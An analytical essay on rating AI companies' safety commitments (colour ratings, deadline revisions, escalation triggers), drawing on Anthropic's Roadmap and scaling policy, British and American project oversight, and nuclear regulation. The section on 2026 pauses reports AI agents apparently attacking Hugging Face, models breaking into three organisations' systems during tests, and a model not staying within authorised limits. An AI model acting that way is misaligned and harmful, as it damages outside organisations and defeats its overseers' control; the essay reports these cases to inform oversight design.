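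A third possibility is to decide which milestones are essential and let only those turn the whole rating red. DTA's *Considerations in determining a Delivery Confidence Assessment (DCA)* takes a similar approach to digital projects. For example, a project without a clear explanation of its purpose might warrant a red rating overall even if everything else is green.

The table compares the three rules for two invented companies. Each has five milestones, four green and one red. Company C's red mark is for failing to stop individual employees from copying its model weights, an essential milestone. Company D's is for being late with a training video about passwords, a non-essential one. Under the averaging rule, a green milestone scores 100 points, a red one scores 0, and an average of 75 or more makes the commitment green. Under the essential-milestone rule, a red mark on any non-essential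 milestone makes the commitment amber.

| Rule | Company C: weights unprotected | Company D: training video late |
|---|---|---|
| Worst milestone | Red | Red |
| Average | Green (80 points) | Green (80 points) |
| Essential milestones | Red | Amber |

Only the last rule distinguishes between the companies. It depends on an honest list of essential milestones, which each company should publish at the start. Otherwise, a company that misses a milestone may claim that it was never essential.

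Averages are also a poor way to summarise a company's commitments as a group. The IPA used to measure the overall health of British projects by counting green as 1, amber as 2 and red as 3, then taking the mean. By that method, the 172 rated projects in March 2026 averaged 2.03, almost the same as if all of them had been amber, but 34 were red. Reporting how many commitments have each colour is just as short and gives readers much more information.

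### Research goals

The example of the 20 controls assumes steady progress, which is a poor assumption for research. A team may have nothing to show for eight months and then solve the problem in a week. Suppose that in June, the automated system Anthropic built for its red-teaming goal had still been finding fewer weaknesses than people did on every question. A rule based on the share of questions completed would have rated the goal red, only months before the system succeeded. Intermediate targets are still worthwhile, but if a research team misses one, the rater should ask for a new estimate of the team's chances before changing the colour.

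Research goals should rarely start green. The DTA warns that high confidence in schedule and cost can be hard to justify until the later stages of a project, unless the technology is very familiar. NISTA also considers it normal for projects to be red early on, while they are still exploring their scope and methods. According to the DTA's *How the Australian Government's digital projects are performing*, more than half of the larger projects that entered central oversight in 2025 with medium confidence or lower reported higher confidence in 2026. The most common reason confidence rose was that projects completed milestones.

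In research, the most useful milestones are often experiments that show whether an approach works. Suppose a company promises to find a reliable way of detecting when its models deceive users. It has three approaches, and it thinks each has a 40% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so the chance that at least one works is about 78%. If, for illustration, green means at least 80%, amber 50% to 79%, and red less than 50%, the commitment is rated amber.

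| Stage | Chance that at least one approach works | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first experiment | 78% | Amber |
| After the first approach fails | 64% | Amber |
| After the second approach fails | 40% | Red |

The red rating is not a criticism of the team's work, since the team may have run every experiment well and on time. The company could make this clear by publishing two colours, one for whether the experiments are on schedule and one for the chance of success. In this case the schedule colour would stay green throughout. Without a separate colour for schedule, researchers would have a reason to postpone an experiment that might give bad news.

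The numbers depend on how accurate the team's estimates are, and the approaches may not be independent. If the first fails because the models give no detectable sign of deception, the others will probably fail too. The company should then lower its estimate well below 64%, and the rating might go straight to red.

### Missing evidence

Sometimes a rater has no evidence, as with the two Anthropic goals due on 1 January 2027 that never appeared in the company's public log. Leaving such goals green until something goes wrong would give a company that was behind a better rating for keeping quiet than for admitting it, and readers would take silence as a sign of progress.

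Government guides treat missing evidence as a problem in itself. Victoria's criteria rate a project's benefits red if the project has no data on them and no system for collecting any. The DTA's lowest band for cost includes projects whose current status is uncertain. The APM group lets reviewers rely on interviews if there are no documents, but says the score should reflect the lack of documents. Similarly, neither Stelling and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues gave a company credit in their AI scorecards for anything it had not described publicly.

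Inside a company, a red rating is often fair when the person responsible for a safeguard cannot say how the work is going, because that means something is wrong with how the company manages the work. An outsider has less reason to assume the worst when information is missing. Wang and colleagues point out that the companies had not promised to publish most of the information needed to check their White House commitments, and may have kept some of it private for security reasons.

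Missing data can also cause false alarms. GAO found that the State Department had not uploaded some data for one of its IT systems because of a fault in its reporting software. The public website rated the system's cost yellow and then red for six months, while GAO's analysis showed it was green the whole time.

Outside raters would do better to use a separate mark, such as grey, for "no evidence". The British government does something similar when it lists a project as exempt because publishing its rating could, for example, harm national security. Grey marks must still count in the total. Otherwise, a company with six green commitments, two amber, one red and five grey could claim that 67% of its rated commitments were green, even though only 43% of all its commitments were.

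As with Anthropic's list of security improvements, an outside auditor could help replace grey marks with colours without revealing anything sensitive. For example, the auditor could confirm that 7 of the 20 security controls pass their tests and that these include all the essential ones.

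## When a rating, or the goal beneath it, should be revised

Suppose a company promises that outside experts will test its safeguards by 30 June. In April, the experts say they cannot finish before 31 August. The rating should fall from green to red because the evidence has changed, though the promise and the deadline have not. If the company then moves the deadline to 31 August, it has changed the baseline, and the work is on time again only because the deadline is later. If it decides to have its own staff do the tests rather than outsiders, it has changed the commitment.

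A green mark in July could therefore mean that the experts finished on time, that the company gave them two more months or that it no longer needs them. To tell these apart, readers need to know whether and when the company changed the colour, the baseline or the commitment.

### Review dates and early reviews

A colour rating with no fixed review date can stay on display long after the facts have changed, as some American government ratings have. The officials in charge of Britain's major projects give NISTA a new rating every quarter. Quarterly ratings are frequent enough for a railway that takes 15 years to build, but Anthropic gave itself only 43 days for one of its Roadmap milestones. Goals with so little time need at least monthly reviews, plus a review within a week of each deadline.

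Anthropic's Roadmap log follows no published schedule. Its 12 notes fall on only six dates, and it has none between 29 July and 19 October 2026, a gap of 82 days. Two security projects were due on 30 September and an alignment goal on 1 October. Someone who checked the log on 10 October would have found no note on whether Anthropic had met any of these deadlines.

A missed intermediate milestone, a transfer of staff to other work or a change in the goal's scope should prompt an immediate review. A rater should also look again if the company brings forward the release of a model that needs the safeguard, because the work then has less time left, even if it is going well. NISTA has begun using software to search the data it already collects for projects at risk of turning red, and says the tool is particularly helpful for projects it is not actively monitoring.

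A company can also change how often it has to check something. Anthropic's record of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) includes an October 2024 admission that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after a three-month limit. It extended the limit to six months, explaining that the extra days had improved the tests and that rushed ones would be worse. The delay was trivial, and Anthropic disclosed it itself, but the next round could now come almost three months later than the old rule allowed and still count as on time. A rater who kept the three-month limit as a second baseline would have shown readers that difference.

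### Why raising a rating should take more evidence

A rating that is too high usually does more harm than one that is too low. Managers may lose months in which they could have fixed a safeguard if its rating is wrongly left at green, but only an afternoon to an unnecessary meeting if it is wrongly lowered to amber. It therefore makes sense to lower a rating on fairly weak evidence and raise it only on strong evidence.

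Suppose a mistaken green does nine times as much harm as a mistaken amber, and let *p* be the chance that the work is on course. The expected harm is 9 × (1 − *p*) from showing green and *p* from showing amber, so green is the better choice only when *p* is above 90%. A team should then lose its green rating if there is more than a 10% chance that the work is off course, and to regain it the team would have to show that the work is more than 90% likely to be on course.

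A rater could lower the colour as soon as an engineer reports that an important test has failed, and look into the details afterwards. To raise it again, the rater could require a finished milestone or a test result that someone outside the team has confirmed. A new manager or a more detailed plan would not be enough.

If teams lose a green rating easily and regain it slowly, they have a reason to keep early warnings to themselves, and a team that has recovered may stay amber for months. The rater can reduce these problems by stating, whenever a rating falls, exactly what result would restore it.

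### Anthropic's isolated-environment project

Anthropic planned to try out isolated networks as part of its extreme-security study, one of its two long-term security projects. On 2 April 2026, it set a deadline of 15 May for Phase 1, the inventory and cost analysis. On 5 May, it moved the deadline to 30 September and, according to its archive, finished the phase that day. Phase 1 took 181 days instead of the planned 43, which made it 138 days late against the original deadline but on time against the new one.

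Anthropic said it wanted to use the resources for its main security goal, the list of improvements due by 1 July 2027, because it expected greater safety benefits from that work. After initial discussions, it also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. These are sensible reasons, and a company that kept to the old date just to protect its rating could end up less secure.

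Anthropic says it will try to avoid making its goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". By its own account, it delayed Phase 1 because its priorities had changed, not because it couldn't execute. Outsiders would struggle to check this, since a company that can't do two projects at once also has to prioritize one. Faster progress on the main security goal would be the best evidence that this was a good choice, but the log has no figures for that progress, and the October note on the goal only adds two new areas to it.

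Anthropic had warned that it might "de-prioritize this project in favor of other work", depending on what it found in Phase 1. Read literally, this allowed it to drop the project after Phase 1, but not to delay Phase 1 itself. Either way, such a clause should not affect the colour, because otherwise a company could avoid every red rating by writing that any of its goals might slip.

The delay looks less serious against an older baseline. In February, before choosing its long-term projects, Anthropic wrote that each should produce a working answer to its main questions within six months. It had started this one by 2 April, so an answer was due around the beginning of October. By then it had built its prototypes, although the log does not record how much they slowed down its staff. On 19 October, it reported that it had begun implementing the controls in its inventory and planned to run models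 in isolated environments soon, despite its doubts in May. A rater could reasonably call the whole project on time and the inventory badly late, so the rater has to state which of them the colour describes.

Anthropic kept the 30 September deadline for its other long-term security project, a prototype of "provable inference", which would show that an answer came from a particular set of model weights and not from weights that an attacker had altered. In the note announcing the project's success, Anthropic renamed the goal "inference verification" because it thought the old name suggested too narrow an approach. The change may be harmless, since the prototype does check which weights produced an answer. Still, when a company loosens a goal's name on the same day it declares the goal achieved, a rater should go back to the original wording, which in this case called for a technique that could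 "reliably, provably" sign the model's outputs.

Even a typing error can make a baseline unclear. After the change in May, the Anthropic Roadmap gave the new deadline for Phase 1 as 30 September in the log and 15 September in the list of goals. Anthropic corrected the list on 29 July. Without the correction, a rater would have counted completion on 20 September as ten days early using the log or five days late using the list.

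### The alignment goal

Anthropic named its alignment goal "Upholding Claude's Constitution", after the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. The goal was due on 1 October 2026, and Anthropic reported the results and retired the goal in a note on 19 October.

Anthropic had done much of the work. It had kept the public Constitution up to date, and its automated assessments measured how well each model they covered followed the Constitution. It fell short in testing its arguments that its models were safe. The goal was to test those arguments thoroughly, probably with models deliberately trained to misbehave. Anthropic ran some of these tests and published the findings.

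Anthropic also stopped routinely doing one check that the goal had included, which was to look for serious conflicts with the Constitution in a representative sample of Claude's training data. The first check found nothing that Anthropic's existing reviews had not already caught, and a recent check of another sample again found nothing.

Anthropic has good reason to revise a goal if doing so stops a check that adds nothing. However, a check could find nothing because it was weak, particularly as the goal covered only conflicts that Claude could detect. Anthropic could test this by planting 50 known conflicts in a sample and counting how many the check finds.

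In July, Anthropic had already changed another part of the goal. Under the February version, it had 90 days to update the public Constitution after "relevant internal updates". Since 10 July, the 90 days have run from the day it deploys a model trained on the new text, whether internally or publicly. If Anthropic revised the Constitution on 1 March and deployed such a model on 1 August, it would have to publish the new text by 30 May under the old rule and by 30 October under the new one. The new rule may well be better, because it doesn't oblige Anthropic to publish drafts it never uses. But it appears in the log as a clarification, and a change that can move a deadline by five months should count as a change to the commitment.

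Retiring the goal left the Roadmap with no dated goal specifically for alignment, one of the four areas it is supposed to cover. Some of the work continues. Anthropic still plans to update the Constitution within 90 days, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists systematic alignment assessments among its planned protections for models that could automate AI research. The Roadmap's goal of monitoring all critical AI development would also help show whether training follows the Constitution. Anthropic says it is still considering which alignment goals would be most effective. On 24 November, the latest notes in the log were still those of 19 October, so Anthropic had not yet announced a replacement.

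### One rule applied to both goals

The table rates both goals under one fixed rule as an illustration, and the colours are not Anthropic's. Green means the company has done everything due by the baseline date or says it expects to. Amber means it is up to 30 days late or has done most but not all of the work. Red means it is more than 30 days late or has left most of the work undone. Grey means it has published too little to judge. Each colour uses only what Anthropic had published by that day.

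| Goal and baseline date | 5 May | 10 October | 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, due 15 May | Red: expected 138 days late | Red: far past the date | Red: finished 138 days late |
| Phase 1, due 30 September | Green: expected on time | Grey: no report yet | Green: finished on time |
| Alignment goal, due 1 October | Green: expected on time | Grey: no report yet | Amber: most of the work done |

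On 5 May, the new deadline alone changed Phase 1 from red to green, although Anthropic had announced only that the work would take longer. The alignment goal was green that day only because Anthropic said it expected to meet all its Roadmap targets on time. Some of the October ratings are debatable. A rater who counted the physical security controls as part of Phase 1 would lower that rating from green to amber, and one who considered thorough testing of the safety arguments essential could rate the alignment goal red.

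NISTA says that a red rating is often natural for large, complex projects while they set a new baseline. An AI company could similarly keep the old colour until someone with authority approves the new plan, then publish ratings against both the original and revised dates.

### How removing items changes the totals

A company can also improve its overall record by removing goals from the list. Anthropic's Roadmap had seven goals on 5 May, and the table shows what had happened to them by 19 October.

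| Goal on 5 May | Position on 19 October |
|---|---|
| Long-term security projects | Finished and removed |
| World-class internal red-teaming | Finished early and removed |
| A roadmap for policymakers | Declared complete on 8 July and removed |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | Retired with some work less extensive than intended |
| Leveling up across the board | Still open, with two areas added |
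| Fully automated attack investigations | Still open |
| "Eyes on everything" monitoring | Still open |

The October Roadmap had five goals, including two new policy goals, and none was due before December. A rater who looked only at that list would find nothing overdue. Their summary would leave out the delay to Phase 1 and the shortfall in the alignment work, and would give Anthropic no credit for the goals it had completed. A rater can use Anthropic's archive to count the former goals too.

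The British government made a much larger cut on 1 April 2026, when it reduced its portfolio of major projects from 189 to about 80. NISTA says this will let it concentrate on the most complex and important projects, while departments manage the others. The cut will make the next set of ratings hard to compare with the last. On 31 March, 34 of the 189 projects (18%) were red. With no change in any project's performance, the red share would rise to about 43% if the government kept all 34 in a portfolio of 80, and fall to zero if it kept none of them.

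Smaller changes can distort the figures too. In the year to March 2026, the portfolio shrank from 213 projects to 189 while the number of red projects rose from 31 to 34, so the red share rose from about 15% to 18%. Even if the number of red projects had stayed at 31, the share would have risen to about 16% because the total was smaller.

NISTA attributes the higher red share to changes in the portfolio's composition, not to significantly worse performance. The smaller number of projects explains only about half of the increase. New projects may explain some of the rest, since they tend to join at an early stage with low delivery confidence. Of the 42 projects that left, 17 were green, 21 amber, three red and one exempt.

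Projects left the portfolio for different reasons. Twenty-six had reported achieving their objectives, but seven closed early, eight no longer met the criteria for the portfolio and one was replaced by another project. NISTA publishes the last ratings of departing projects and shows how projects have moved between colours since the previous year. An AI company could do the same by listing every goal from its previous report with its last colour, and giving the reason for removing any that it has dropped.

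### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

A company sometimes replaces the policy that contains its commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. This implied that Anthropic would pause if the protections were not ready.

The commitment had an exception. Williams and Freund explain that, since its second version, the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to make the case for regulation to the US government.

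Version 3.0 dropped the pause commitment in February 2026. Anthropic promised to maintain its existing protections whatever its competitors did. But it moved some stronger measures, such as security that could stop foreign governments from stealing model weights, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. This gave it a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act. American politics had also turned towards competition and economic growth, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest protections alone.

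Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Version 3.4 of the policy says that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means Anthropic withdrew the promise before any competitor had put it in that position.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on version 3.0, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that companies know too little about the future to choose binding commitments well, and that a bad commitment can force them to work on things that do little for safety. He also thinks the old policy put strong pressure on Anthropic's staff to conclude that a model was not highly dangerous, because the opposite conclusion could have forced the company to stop development. He says he felt this pressure, though he does not think the staff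 made unreasonable decisions. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals, like those on the Roadmap, and wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that any loosening is wrong. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think honesty about its constraints is better than a promise it would not keep. But they also think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because doing so would damage its reputation less. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, a trend that the AI Safety Index has also criticised. They think Anthropic could have added some commitments that were fairly easy to meet,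 such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level. A rater could easily check either one.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly before it had to. But he argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, and that it should lose some trust for this even if it was right to change course. He cites Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He also cites Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, who once told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger has since said he meant that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never change. Habryka, despite his criticism, thinks the old policy was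 unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it.

In a second post, Mowshowitz calls the new policy a plan of action and says it contains no real commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time and decides for itself whether its safety arguments are strong enough. He objects most to the lack of a test that a model must pass before release, but he welcomes a new requirement that the board approve some decisions.

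Karnofsky, Williams and Freund, and Mowshowitz all prefer an open revision to quietly breaking the promise later. They disagree mainly about whether breaking a promise is itself harmful when the replacement is better. Karnofsky makes a good case that the old policy was flawed, but that does little for people who chose to support or join Anthropic because of it. A promise is most useful to outsiders when the company would rather not keep it. If a company drops its promises whenever it thinks it has a better idea, outsiders can learn little from them beyond what it currently intends to do.

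Karnofsky replies that the policy is not easy to change, because he spent about a year working for this revision. Smaller changes have come faster, with four more versions by 8 July. Some were improvements, such as giving the trust that helps oversee Anthropic the power to approve outside reviewers. Another version changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 refers to weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, while in October the Roadmap still referred to damage "far beyond" it. A rater should therefore record which version of a policy each rating uses.

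None of the three colours suits a withdrawn commitment. Readers would take green to mean that Anthropic still promises to pause, and red to mean that it is behind with its work. A rater should mark the commitment "withdrawn", with the date and its last colour, and keep it on the list. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it appropriate, but any company is free to do that, so the clarification does not replace the old commitment.

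### What a revision record should contain

An honest revision record includes the old date, the new date, the reason for the change, who approved it, and the rating against each date. The table shows what this could look like for Phase 1 of Anthropic's isolated-environment project, using the same illustrative colour rule as before.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old date | 15 May 2026 |
| New date | 30 September 2026, announced on 5 May |
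| Reason | Anthropic moved resources to its main security goal because it expected greater safety benefits. |
| Approver | Not named in the log |
| Rating on 5 May | Red against the old date, green against the new one |
| Rating on completion | Red against the old date, green against the new one |

Anthropic already publishes the dates and the reason for a change, from which an outsider can work out everything else except who approved it. Naming the approver would show whether the people doing the work had given themselves more time. Anthropic could make its Responsible Scaling Officer, who already oversees compliance with the policy, responsible for approving changes, and require board approval for changes to the most important goals.

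When a company changes a commitment's wording, the record should quote both versions and explain what the company may now do, or no longer has to do. The original deadline should stay in the record until the work is finished, even if the deadline changes. If a company postpones a goal by two months on three occasions, each time just before the deadline, the goal will never be late against its current deadline, even though it is six months behind the original plan.

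## What an amber or red rating sets off

A company can rate its projects honestly and keep a full record of its old deadlines, but still leave a project red for a year. An escalation trigger makes that harder. It is a condition, such as a red rating or two late milestones, that requires a named person or body to act.

### The parts of an escalation trigger

Suppose a company adopts this rule. When a safeguard turns red, the head of safety tells the chief executive within two working days. Within ten working days, the chief executive must add staff, reduce the scope of the work or postpone the release that depends on it. If the safeguard is still red 30 days later, the board takes over the decision.

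The rule has a condition, a named person who must be told, a deadline, a required decision and a consequence if nothing improves. Without a named person, everyone who sees the red rating may assume someone else is dealing with it. The deadline prevents the chief executive from discussing the problem at every monthly meeting without settling it. Listing the possible decisions rules out just asking for another report, and referring the problem to the board limits how long a weak decision can stand.

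The company should also decide in advance which test result would end the escalation.

### Choosing the condition

In this invented example, an AI company is building a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The filter is due on 1 October 2027, and the company plans to release a model that needs it on 1 November. The rating falls to amber on 1 May and stays amber at every monthly review until it turns red on 1 September. The company postpones the filter's deadline by two weeks on 1 July and again on 1 August.

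The table shows when four possible conditions would first apply.

| Condition | First applies | Days left before the release |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast chance of turning red within three months is above 30% | 1 June | 153 |
| Amber at three reviews in a row | 1 July | 123 |
| Second postponement | 1 August | 92 |
| Red rating | 1 September | 61 |

A condition based on red is the simplest, and outsiders can check it if the company publishes its ratings. But here it is triggered last, and it is never triggered by a project that stays amber until its deadline. If the British government had acted only on red ratings, it would have ignored the 109 major projects rated amber in March 2026.

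A time limit on amber ratings catches projects that stay amber too long. Research goals need a longer limit than routine work because they may deserve an amber rating for most of their duration. If the limit is based on consecutive amber reviews, a team could restart the count with one generous green, so it is safer to count the amber ratings in, say, the last five reviews.

Counting postponements catches projects whose deadlines keep moving, but it can miss a single long delay. Anthropic postponed the first phase of its isolated-environment project only once, but by 138 days, while the two postponements in the example add up to 28 days. A limit on total delay would treat both cases more sensibly.

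A forecast gives the most time to act, but it is also the condition most likely to raise a false alarm. A company can use all four conditions if it keeps its response to the early ones small.

### Extra support for red projects in Britain

When a British major project is rated red, NISTA gives it deeper and more targeted support, tackling the critical issues first and sending in experts quickly. Its support for projects includes independent scrutiny, commercial and financial specialists, and specific recommendations. The department in charge stays accountable for the project.

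Extra support is a sensible response to a rating that often reflects how hard a project is, because a fine or a budget cut would penalise departments for attempting difficult projects. But "quickly" is not a deadline, and extra support doesn't settle what should happen to a project that stays red for years. NISTA says it has defined its escalation routes more clearly and shortened the time between a review and a decision, which should help.

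Only one project went from red to green in the year to March 2026. That is weak evidence that the support doesn't work, because moving from red to amber is also an improvement, and the projects in the most trouble receive the most help. To measure the support's effect, NISTA would need to compare the most heavily supported projects with similar red projects that received less help.

NISTA also tries to act before a project turns red. It is adding flags from its Early Warning System software to its reviews and hopes to make its support more preventive over time.

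Even a good warning system would produce many false alarms. In March 2026, 138 projects were green or amber. Suppose that ten of them will turn red within a year, and that the system flags 80% of those ten and 10% of the other 128. It would flag eight projects that will turn red and about 13 that will not. These rates are invented, but the problem arises whenever most projects are not about to turn red. A short review is a reasonable response to a flag, but freezing the budgets of all 21 flagged projects would needlessly harm about 13 of them.

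### The four-quarter rule for American IT projects

Title 40 of the U.S. Code attaches a much harsher consequence to a bad rating for a major IT investment at a large federal agency. Congress passed the rule in 2014 with a five-year limit, then removed the limit in 2017.

Each agency's chief information officer rates the risk of its investments. If an investment is rated high risk for four consecutive quarters, the officer and the investment's manager must review it in consultation with the White House budget office. They have to identify the root causes, judge how far the agency can fix them and estimate the chance of success. The budget office must then send the results to committees in both houses of Congress.

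If the investment is still high risk one year after the review, the budget office must refuse requests for more money to develop, modernise or enhance it. It must keep refusing until the agency's chief information officer determines that the agency has dealt with the root causes and can deliver the rest of the investment on time and within budget. The Department of Defense is exempt from this limit.

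The rule names the people responsible and ends with a sanction, but it is slow. If an investment were high risk in every quarter of 2027 and the agency completed its review on 31 March 2028, the limit on funds could not begin before 31 March 2029, more than two years after the first high-risk rating. A single quarter at medium risk in 2027 would have restarted the count.

The law also has a serious gap because it sets no deadline for the review. The funding limit takes effect one year after the review ends, so an agency that never completes a review never reaches the limit. It would be safer to count the year from the fourth bad rating, whether or not the review is complete.

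GAO's *IT Portfolio Management* (2024) found that eight agencies had investments that had been high risk for four consecutive quarters. Five of them did not hold the required review, and the other three held reviews that didn't meet the law's specific requirements. The budget office had carried out none of its three duties under the rule, which were to take part in the reviews, report the results to Congress and refuse funding.

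The budget office disagreed with how GAO had identified high-risk investments. It believed none met the legal criteria, so none had to lose funding. GAO replied that its method followed the budget office's own guidance. The budget office acknowledged this and said it was clarifying the guidance, but by September 2025 it had no progress to report on any of GAO's ten recommendations to it.

A dispute like this is more likely when the condition doesn't match the colours people see. According to GAO in 2016, the public website showed investments with "high" and "moderately high" risk as red. The law refers only to high risk, so on a literal reading an investment could be red for years without needing a review. An AI company can avoid this problem by basing its triggers on the ratings it publishes.

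The Department of Homeland Security also told GAO that it had not held a review scheduled for early in the 2025 financial year because it had already resolved the cause of the programme's low score. That may be right, and a pointless review wastes time, but an agency that can cancel its own review on these grounds needs someone else to confirm that the problem is solved.

### Colours and intervention at American nuclear reactors

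The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ties its response much more closely to colours. Since 2000, under its Reactor Oversight Process, it has rated inspection findings and performance measures at nuclear power plants green, white, yellow or red, in increasing order of importance for safety. These ratings don't track progress, so a red finding means a serious weakness at a reactor rather than a late project.

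The NRC has long used a table in its inspection manual, called the Action Matrix, to turn these colours into five levels of oversight. This is a simplified version.

| Level | What puts a reactor there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every result is green. | It carries out its normal inspections, and the operator fixes minor problems. |
| 2 | One or two results are white. | It sends inspectors to check that the operator has found and fixed the cause. |
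| 3 | One result is yellow, or several in a related area are white. | It carries out a broader inspection, and more senior officials become involved. |
| 4 | One result is red, or several are yellow. | It sends a large team to examine the whole plant and closely follows the operator's improvement plan. |
| 5 | The NRC no longer has confidence that the operator can run the plant safely. | It does not allow the reactor to operate. |

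In 2011, for example, the NRC issued a red finding to Browns Ferry Unit 1 in Alabama because a valve in an emergency cooling system had failed. That finding alone moved the reactor to level 4.

Operators know in advance roughly what each colour will bring, so they don't have to negotiate a response with the regulator during a crisis. Smaller problems also add up, and an AI company could apply the same principle by treating three late safeguards against the same threat as seriously as one red safeguard, since an attacker might exploit all three gaps together. A reactor whose problems in one area persist for more than a year can also move from level 3 to level 4.

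Copying the whole system would be a mistake. The NRC has legal authority over reactors, inspectors at every plant and decades of data on equipment failures. AI companies mostly rate themselves, and nobody can yet say with similar confidence how much a missing safeguard adds to the risk. The matrix also applies only to problems that somebody has found, and serious corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio went unnoticed for years.

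### What Anthropic has written down about missed goals

Anthropic has published rules for disclosing a missed Roadmap goal, but none that require a named person to decide what to do about it. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must discuss missed goals and changes to the Roadmap in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report, then promptly share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company and can choose some of its directors.

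This can take a long time. Each Risk Report covers the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic published a report on 1 February that covered the situation on 2 January, the report could leave out a goal missed on 3 January. The next report might not appear until 1 August, almost seven months after the miss. The directors would probably hear much sooner, since Anthropic also promises updates on whether it achieves its goals, but that promise has no deadline.

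The Responsible Scaling Officer is the obvious person to act on a late goal, since the officer's duties include making sure the policy has enough resources and approving decisions on developing and releasing models. But the policy doesn't require the officer to add staff, or even to record a decision, when a goal is late.

Anthropic has a stronger procedure for breaches of the policy. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and Anthropic must investigate promptly and update the board on the reports every quarter. It must also promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Missing a Roadmap goal is not a breach, because Anthropic doesn't treat the goals as hard commitments, so a miss that is openly reported leads only to a paragraph in a report. Leaving the miss out of a Risk Report would be a breach and could lead to an investigation.

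The Trust has gained some useful powers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) required the company to consult it when choosing outside reviewers. Since 29 April 2026, according to Anthropic's record of policy updates, the Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the reviewers and receives regular briefings. It could, for example, request a review of only the section on missed goals. Anthropic would ask the reviewers to comment within 30 days, and they could recommend ways to reduce the risk, but the policy doesn't oblige Anthropic to follow their advice.

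If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that its models add little to the risks other companies' models already pose, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. This is the closest they come to having a veto. A late safeguard doesn't itself require their approval, though it could make such an argument necessary.

The policy also includes promises to delay AI development and deployment, all of which depend on competitors. They apply only to models capable enough to automate or greatly speed up AI research. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good. In other circumstances, it says only that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make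 its models safer.

These rules could soon matter for one Roadmap goal, the central record of AI development due on 1 January. The record is among the protections Anthropic plans to have in place when its models can automate the work of large research teams, which it thinks might happen as soon as early 2027. If the record isn't ready by then, Anthropic will have failed to carry out part of its own policy. Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not meet the commitments it has made to keep whatever its competitors do.

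Anthropic may have stricter rules that it does not publish. In May 2026, it decided not to set a new goal on data retention because, it said, other internal processes would put enough pressure on the work. Outsiders cannot tell what those processes are or whether they include deadlines.

No other developer appears to have published a rule that limits training or release when a safety milestone is late. Some developers require safeguards at capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, calls for sufficient safeguards before the company releases a model with a high level of dangerous capability. Such a rule can delay a release if the safeguards aren't ready, but it doesn't apply when a safeguard is six months late and the company's models are still below the threshold.

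### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026 for reasons other than a rating. In July, OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, according to the Axios report *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, adds that the company's largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

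Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI paused more work in September after another incident. It also shelved the October release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

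These decisions show that both companies can stop valuable work at short notice. But most of the pauses came after something had gone wrong, and nobody outside the companies could have predicted how long they would last. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards, but it didn't name a test those safeguards had to pass.

An escalation trigger based on milestones might have prompted action earlier if the safeguards that failed had been behind schedule, but there is no public evidence that they were. A safeguard can be finished on time and still fail, so a company needs triggers for incidents and bad test results as well as for delays.

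### A ladder for one late filter

The company with the late filter could combine several triggers into a series of steps, each involving more senior people and more disruptive decisions than the last. The details below are illustrative.

| Condition | Who hears, and how soon | Decision required within ten working days | If nothing improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First amber rating | The head of safety, on the same day | Approve a recovery plan that includes a dated test result that would restore green. | The chief executive hears at the third amber review in a row. |
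| Third amber review in a row, or more than two weeks of total postponement | The chief executive, within two working days | Move staff from other projects, or record the reason for refusing. | The board's safety committee hears after 30 days. |
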